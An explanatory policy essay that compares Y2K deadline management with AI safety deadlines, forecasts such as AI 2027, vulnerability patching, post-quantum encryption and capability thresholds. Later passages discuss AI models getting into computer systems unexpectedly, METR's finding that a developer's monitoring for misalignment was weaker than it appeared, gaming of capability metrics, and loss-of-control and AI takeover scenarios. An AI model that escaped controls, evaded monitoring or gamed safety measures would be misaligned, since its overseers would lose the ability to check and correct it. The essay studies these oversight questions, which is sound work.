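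*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objected that the law is hard to keep up to date because it relies on a yearly agency report to identify what has become obsolete. Y2K had a similar problem, as two-digit years stayed in the federal standard for almost two decades, partly because nobody was required to review it. A yearly report is a weak safeguard, but it does require someone to check the law.

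There is little public evidence yet on whether companies comply. Incident reports in both states are confidential, and California's Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries only from 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some power to verify what they say. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step but recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate models. The state and the companies it regulates need people with the same expertise, and some of the study's contributors have since moved to each, including one now at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

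New York is preparing late. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's AI oversight office in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration site on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The FAA also put someone in charge of Y2K long after it knew the date. But New York's duties continue after 1 January, so an office that is too small on the first day can still grow to the size it needs.

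In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to add requirements for independent verification, auditors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown controls. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the state must say by 1 May 2027 what qualifies an organization to audit AI companies under a voluntary scheme, and a compulsory register of AI auditors starts in 2029. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. Moses also mentions a threat to these measures, a Justice Department task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. Companies cannot move the state's dates, but a federal court or Congress might cancel them.

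### New dates from the White House

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with President Trump. The pledge set no dates. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls.

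On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on some dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

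The companies had four weeks to find an auditor, and the first date falls four months before California defines what an AI auditor should be. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and nothing requires the companies to show the reports to anyone outside. A company could therefore meet every date before its auditor has done any work. The January board meetings would be a better sign if the companies published what the boards had asked. The pledge improves on the Seoul commitments in one way, because a government task force backs it and has already called the companies back once to ask for dates, as Koskinen did every month with late agencies.

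### Which features were missing

The AI dates had only some of the five features that made the Y2K date effective.

| | Could someone move or cancel it? | Who was covered? | Could outsiders check? | Was the method known? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | Yes, each company could ignore it | 20 volunteers | Publication only | Partly | Bad publicity |
| 2023 executive order | Yes, the president | Mainly federal agencies | Yes, for most tasks | Yes, for most tasks | Embarrassment within government |
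| EU high-risk duties | Yes, the legislators, and they did | Everyone selling or using such systems in the EU | Not without standards | Mostly not | Large fines |
| State laws | Yes, state or federal lawmakers and the courts | Large developers, and some smaller ones | Documents, but not incident reports | For reporting, yes | Fines |
| White House accord | Yes, the signatories | Six volunteers | Hiring, but not results | Not yet | Bad publicity |

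All of these dates could be changed, so that alone cannot explain why some were met and others were not. The executive order's dates and the first European ones were just as easy to change, and people met them. Where the work lapsed, something different was missing each time. The eight Seoul signatories had no one to answer to. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines without a penalty, and the companies that depended on them had no method. The executive order had clear tasks and constant checking, but its authority lasted only while the president who signed it was in office.

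The European case also shows that a penalty cannot make up for a missing method. The AI Act allows much larger fines than California's law, yet its high-risk duties were delayed because legislators were unwilling to fine companies for failing to follow instructions that did not exist. Managers with a Y2K problem did have methods to follow. Anyone setting a date for AI safety has to ask first whether the people it binds could meet it if they tried. Companies can write a framework, report an incident or hire an auditor, and those duties have mostly taken effect on time. Keeping a model's risk below a threshold is harder, and so far only the companies themselves decide whether they have done it.

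## Forecasts of advanced AI treated as deadlines

Legislators and companies can decide what their own deadlines require, but nobody decides when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who want to prepare for it have only forecasts, and a careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The figures below are illustrative.

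| Year AGI arrives | Chance, judged at the start of 2025 | Chance, if it has not arrived by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 5 percent | |
| 2027 | 20 percent | |
| 2028 | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| 2029 | 12 percent | 16 percent |
| 2030 | 8 percent | 11 percent |
| Later or never | 40 percent | 53 percent |

In the first column of chances, 2027 is the most likely single year (the mode) for AGI to arrive, with a 20 percent chance. The median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2029. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster drops the years that have passed and scales up the chances for the rest, which makes 2028 the most likely year. A consistent forecaster can therefore name the coming year as the most likely one several times in a row, which looks like an excuse to anyone who heard only the year. The change is visible in the median, which moves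 from 2029 to after 2030.

Such a forecast includes no task for anyone to complete, so nobody can check compliance with it the way Horn did with federal agencies. People can only compare it with events, which shows how accurate the forecaster was.

### The scenario that became a date

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop from mid-2025 to 2030. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Eli Lifland did much of the modeling, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, AI comes close to automating coding at a fictional American company in early 2027, and China steals the company's model. The AI then speeds up its own development and by the end of the year far exceeds people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the companies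 keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down for a few months and people keep control.

The authors wrote that they were aiming for accuracy, not making recommendations. They compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On the scenario's website, AI Futures Project's *About Us* calls April 2027 the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. When the scenario appeared, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

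Many readers of *AI 2027* remembered only the year. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland said that the title had contributed to this and that people had focused on the timing more than the team expected. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that they did not know when AGI would be built.

Two months later, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. It said that some of them implied the team had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the team's old most likely year with a later median, which made the revision look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved back by about two and a half years. Several articles mistook Lifland's later dates for Kokotajlo's, because the project's website displayed Lifland's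 by default. The team accepted part of the blame because it had not shown its old medians prominently. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, presents the forecast as a schedule, although the article reports that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess.

### How far the forecast has moved

Kokotajlo's median was 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020. The later changes were smaller but went in both directions.

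| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. FutureSearch (2026), which had supplied independent forecasts for the scenario, observed that the two men had moved toward its more cautious view during 2025 and then "snapped back".

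The team also checked its story against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It also listed predictions that had not come true. For example, the story had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. The team graded its own forecast, and the result depends on how it combines the measures. Still, the grading let readers judge the forecast before 2027, which they could not have done if the team had given only a date.

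*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the team's forecast again on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. The team calculated from these figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

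Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

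The team's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, yet the team calls for a pause in the same post. If companies did pause and 2027 passed without AGI, the forecast would remain untested, but many people would count it as a failure. This would be another case of the preparedness paradox, because the pause the team wants would make its forecast look wrong.

### What a near date gains and what it costs

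The argument for publishing near dates is that they make people act. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, and that many of them had rightly concluded that AGI could come quickly. He thought that people now entering AI safety because of the scenario probably understood the danger better than those who came by other routes. Almost a million people visited the website in its first weeks. In September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. The visits and testimony are signs of attention, but they do not show how many people changed jobs or how much money followed, and Lifland gave no count. Kokotajlo and colleagues also argued that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right.

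In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the near dates backfired: the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the US government that it had to have the technology. He also fears that people will ignore the warning when AGI really is close. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who called the warners' forecasts wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus does not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the companies' own promises, though the companies spread the same message with much larger advertising budgets. He also wants far more work on safety and says that even ten or twenty years is not long, so he differs from Kokotajlo mainly over dates.

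Some of the strongest objections come from people more worried than Marcus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn that AI could cause human extinction, thought the title *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained in time, and he now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

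A near date also changes which work seems worthwhile. Suppose someone in early 2025 had to choose between a quick project that would be ready by the end of 2026 and a slow one, such as training new researchers, that would be ready by the end of 2029. Each is useful only if it is ready before AGI. On the illustrative probabilities above, the quick project has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time and the slow one 48 percent, so the slow one is the better choice if it would do about twice as much good. Someone who treated 2027 as a near certainty might give the slow project a 5 percent chance, and it would then have to do about twenty times as much good. Programmers facing 1 January 2000 chose windowing over date expansion for a similar reason, though their deadline was a known date.

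Work that builds lasting capacity loses out when people treat forecasts of advanced AI as deadlines. Mowshowitz offers a sensible rule for avoiding this. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Separating what people predicted from what others remember them predicting helps in judging this criticism.

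| Alleged false alarm | What people said | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays the release of GPT-2, 2019 | People might misuse it, for example to spread misinformation | It was not a forecast of catastrophe |
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause, and a statement on extinction risk, 2023 | The danger is serious; neither gave a date | No date to miss |
| Proposals to regulate models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, 2023 | Such models need strict safeguards | They were policies, though the threshold now looks far too low |
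| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | The range runs from 2028 to 2043 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky on nanotechnology, around 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010 | Yes |

The last case is a real failure. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews Yudkowsky's early writing and finds dramatic, confident beliefs about technology, the older of which turned out wrong. That is a reason to discount his confidence, but it is little reason to discount the views of Hinton or Kokotajlo, who reached them separately and gave ranges.

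Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, which makes its forecast the first prominent near-term one to come due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers the forecast unlikely to come true but gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

Critics often group warnings with sales talk. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of extinction, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, compared the warnings to Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars. Those were executives' promises about products, and their failure is not evidence of whether a departing employee is right. A month before METR's estimate, Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all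 humans*, was more careful. He told readers not to worry about Coxon's suggestion that humans might be gone within five years, but thought Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the companies believed.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thinks people dismiss these warnings partly because of how they are delivered. He points to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who mentioned a risk of extinction above 10 percent as if it were a fun fact. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a chance of "maybe 20%" that AI would end normal life within a year, but put it deep inside paragraphs of qualifications. If Wennerberg is right, many people stopped listening before any predicted date had passed, so failed predictions may not be the main reason they dismiss the warnings.

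### What a quiet year should do to trust

How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener trusts a skeptic and a forecaster equally, 50 percent each. The skeptic gives a 2 percent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of a certain year, and the forecaster gives 20 percent. If the year ends without AGI, the skeptic had put the chance of that at 98 percent and the forecaster at 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, trust in the forecaster becomes

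(0.80 × 0.5) / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.89 ≈ 0.45

The same calculation for other forecasts gives very different results.

| Forecaster's chance of AGI by that year | Trust in the forecaster if AGI does not arrive | Trust in the forecaster if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 45 percent | 91 percent |
| 35 percent | 40 percent | 95 percent |
| 65 percent | 26 percent | 97 percent |
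| 95 percent | 5 percent | 98 percent |

A forecaster who gives an event a 20 percent chance therefore loses little trust if it doesn't happen and gains a lot if it does. In early 2026, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20 percent, so an attentive listener would barely have trusted him less if it had not arrived by then. A listener who had read only the headlines might have thought he said 95 percent and stopped trusting him. The November forecast did put more trust at risk, since a member of the team who said 65 percent would lose about half of the listener's trust if the forecast did not come true.

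Forecasters also lose trust when they repeat a warning and nothing happens. Suppose a reader starts out trusting a forecaster who says 20 percent every year and a skeptic who says 2 percent equally. If nothing happens, trust in the forecaster falls from 50 percent to about 35 percent after three years and 12 percent after ten. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar point without the arithmetic. He compared talk about AI risk to a looping sound that seems to rise forever, and proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like mid-2025. He admitted that he could not define this condition precisely, but agreeing in advance on what would change one's mind is a good idea, and few forecasters do it. As of November 2026, his condition seems unlikely to be met, because AI is already speeding up AI research.

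### How people respond to false alarms

Real audiences do not apply Bayes' rule, and the best evidence on how they respond to false alarms comes from severe weather. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornadoes in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms. It estimates that where the share was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, a similar tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although residents' impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the real one.

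*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter. In 1996, South Carolina officials ordered evacuations for two hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that these false alarms had little influence on most residents' later decisions.

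The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Casualty counts reflect what people did, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the researchers could not control for. In surveys, people may remember or describe their own behavior too favorably. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but less than the fable implies.

People will probably be less forgiving of false warnings about AI than about tornadoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour and costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even if most warnings are false. Pausing AI development would cost companies billions of dollars. People warned of a tornado can also often see the storm and know that tornadoes have killed people nearby, while nobody has experienced a takeover by AI.

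People may respond better to warnings that are sometimes wrong if forecasters include probabilities. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, and the advice they received was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more and decide better. The participants saw the result of each decision, so they could learn what a probability meant. People can't practice this way with a forecast of AGI. The nearest substitute is intermediate predictions like those the *AI 2027* team graded.

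## Repeated deadlines, capability thresholds and permanent inspection

Even a good forecast of advanced AI doesn't give the people who must prepare for it a fixed deadline. Preparations also go out of date. The Y2K plans that helped Wall Street in September 2001 were less than two years old. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis has a 10 percent chance each year, and that plans, contact lists and skills lose a quarter of their value every year unless someone renews them.

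| When people prepare | Average readiness when the crisis comes |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 23 percent |
| Every three years | 59 percent |
| Every year | 75 percent |
| Once, just before a known date | 100 percent |

A single effort keeps 75 percent of its value if the crisis comes after one year, 56 percent after two and 42 percent after three. The table shows averages over all the years in which the crisis might come, on the assumption that it always strikes just before the next renewal. When nobody knows the date of the crisis, regular renewal matters far more than the quality of the first effort. Getting people to renew is difficult, and an obvious idea is to replace one big deadline with a series of small ones.

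### What the deadline experiments found

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence for that idea came from Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In their main experiment, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had a text due every week, another chose its own dates, and the third had all three texts due on the final day. The weekly group reportedly found the most errors and the final-day group the fewest. In a second study, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote three short papers. Those with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly got better grades than those who chose their own.

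The journal retracted the article on 2 September 2026. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), had examined a data file that came from Ariely's email account in 2006. In it, the weekly group found 136 errors on average and the final-day group 71, a gap larger than the typical difference in height between men and women. Of the 20 students with a single deadline, 18 had a "twin" who found the same number of errors in each of the three texts. Their *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* showed that 13 of the 49 final grades in the section that chose its own deadlines did not match the grading formula. Twelve of the 13 differences favored the hypothesis.

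They concluded that someone had tampered with the data. Wertenbroch, who said he had never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the paper to be retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and doubled the pay and the penalties. Deadlines made no significant difference to the number of errors found, the days of delay or the earnings. Fewer than half of the participants handed in all three texts. About nine in ten of those allowed to set their own deadlines did so, which suggests that people want deadlines even when deadlines do not help them.

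The same two economists had already found signs that deadlines can do harm. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), students had two weeks to alphabetize three lists of 150 or 200 words, for $15 a list. They got nothing for a list that was late or contained a mistake. Students with only a final deadline completed 47.0 percent of the lists, those with evenly spaced deadlines 40.6 percent, and those who could set their own 36.8 percent. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant.

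The timing of the work helps explain the result. Students with intermediate deadlines tended to start shortly before each one, made mistakes, and ran out of time to correct them. Students without intermediate deadlines kept finishing lists later on. Students who gave up on one list were likely to abandon the rest. An earlier experiment by Burger and colleagues, which Hyndman and Bisin summarize, had a similar result. Participants earned $95 if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 percent of those without weekly targets succeeded, compared with about 40 percent of those with them.

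The students worked alone for small sums, while a federal agency has managers, auditors and a budget. Still, dividing a task into dated parts does not seem to be enough to get it done. The finding about giving up resembles what happened after Seoul, when most companies that missed the date never published a framework. People working to a series of dates need a reason to continue after they miss one, and for the Y2K agencies that reason was the arrival of 1 January 2000.

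### A new date for every flaw

In computer security, new attacks are a reason to keep setting deadlines. Since November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian government networks, has kept a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that it has evidence attackers are using. Federal agencies must repair each flaw in the catalog by a set date, and the work continues as CISA adds new ones.

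By late 2023, federal agencies working under this system had fixed more than 12 million instances of the flaws in the catalog, which had over 1,000 entries. According to CISA's own figures, reported by SecurityWeek, agencies made 7 million of those fixes that year, and the number of listed flaws they left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. The directive that created the deadlines required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed a date, according to SecurityWeek.

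The catalog succeeded where Stephen Horn's security report cards had failed, probably because it turned a general problem into small ones that resembled Y2K. Each entry has a date and usually a known repair, and a network scan can show whether an agency has made it. This partly answers the White House budget office's old objection that Y2K methods suited only finite problems.

By 2026 the pace of attacks was straining the system. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* (2026) quotes Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to finish rose to 43 days. These figures cover organizations in general, so they do not show that federal agencies did worse. CISA said that AI was helping both researchers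 and attackers find flaws much faster, and that defenders were already struggling to keep up.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that sets each deadline by the danger. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, an agency asks four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
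- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must repair it within three days and must also check whether attackers have already got in. Staff may leave less dangerous flaws until the next system upgrade. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of flaws needed repair within three days and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. An agency can change its deadline by reducing the danger, for example by disconnecting the system from the internet.

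Agencies must meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026, so it is too early for compliance figures. FedRAMP (2026), the government program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory on the same day. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline, and he expected such deadlines to be frequent. If he is right, agencies may start to see the dates as unrealistic and take even the less urgent ones less seriously.

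The system's main limitation as a model for AI is that a flaw enters the catalog only after attackers have used it. That is acceptable when the first victim loses some data and thousands of others can then protect themselves, but it would be a poor way to prepare for a catastrophe that might happen only once.

### Encryption and an event of unknown date

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a closer parallel, because people are preparing for something that has never happened. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, but nobody knows when one will exist.

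The work has to start long before then, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. Let x be the number of years a secret must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. The owner is already late if

x + y > z

A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs 5 years to change its systems should start 25 years before a quantum computer can break its encryption. If that happens in 2040, the hospital should have started in 2015. The date is unknown, but owners can still use this rule to decide which systems to change first.

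Governments have replaced the unknown date with official deadlines, which range from 2029 to 2035 depending on the body. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first finished standards for quantum-resistant encryption. It also proposed to discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and to disallow them after 2035. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organizations until 2028 to identify what they have to change, until 2031 to finish the most important changes and until 2035 to complete the rest. The 2028 deadline is for an inventory, which US federal agencies lacked when Y2K work began.

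Progress has been fastest where a few companies could make the change for everyone. The network company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the web traffic it handled from people already used quantum-resistant encryption, mainly because browser makers had built it in, so most users didn't have to do anything. The digital signatures that prove who sent a message are harder to replace, as are devices that rarely receive updates.

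On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results found by one of its unreleased models about lattices, the mathematical structures on which the main new standards rely. One paper describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning that its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than the exponential growth that makes a problem safe to rely on. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

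In the same week, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to its replacements, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The security of both the old methods and their replacements therefore looks less certain than it did, and the official dates for switching may be too late.

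A four-digit year will work until 9999, but no encryption method comes with such a guarantee. In July 2026 an Anthropic model working with one researcher took 60 hours to find a serious weakness in HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a new signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. An organization that changes its encryption once and closes the project is in the same position as the banks that windowed their programs in 1999, because its fix may not last. A successful move would leave the organization knowing where it uses encryption and able to replace a method quickly, so that it can change again when it needs to.

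### Thresholds in place of dates

A capability threshold does not depend on a date. The company or government decides in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it must have certain safeguards. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a rule settles who acts and how without anyone predicting when. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed that a threshold can stop work that a company wants to continue.

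A capability threshold works only if somebody keeps testing whether models have crossed it. The Y2K fault would have appeared on 1 January 2000 whether or not anyone had looked for it, but a company that stops testing, or tests badly, may cross a threshold without knowing. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ a great deal and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disagreement over whether it has can itself prevent action. Thresholds also bind only the developer, and the frameworks do not settle what a government should do when it learns that a company has crossed one.

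On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a version that would apply to every leading company. The companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

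To calculate it, testers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because any two companies could calculate it on the same text and compare the results.

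Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the question, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would not prevent those gains.

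Something similar happened in 1999, when OMB counted windowed systems and fully repaired ones as equally compliant and many programmers chose windowing. Kaplan's objection seems right if perplexity is the only measure. A group of measures, including tests of dangerous skills, would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. The exchange still has some value because two competitors have publicly discussed which number should limit them, and one has published its own number.

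### Inspectors inside the companies

The weakness of self-testing is one reason to put outsiders inside the companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR the kind of access its employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

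Like the work of the Defense Department's permanent audit offices, this assessment is continuous and does not depend on guessing a date. But unlike bank examiners, whom a bank cannot ask to leave, the AI assessors are there by invitation.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, shows what a critical outsider can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals people did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was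 weaker than it had appeared.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, a favorable review from July becomes less reliable as the models improve. A new review after each major release or large gain in ability would suit this problem better than a yearly one.

### Preparing for many crises at once

Inspection may reveal a danger, but a government must also be able to respond to it. British planners put an influenza pandemic at the top of their list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but they did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Wall Street's Y2K plans had a similar gap in 2001 because they were designed for only one firm being out of action. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that governments stop ranking AI risks by likelihood and ask which abilities would be useful in many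 crises.

They begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a seizure of power with its help, and AI-assisted biological and computer attacks. For each kind they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for every combination, which gives up to eight per kind. This keeps planners from considering only the scenarios they already fear. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 were about terrorism.

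For each scenario, raters then judge whether each government ability, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with allies, would apply, whether the government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. An ability counts as "no-regret" if it applies in many scenarios and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects.

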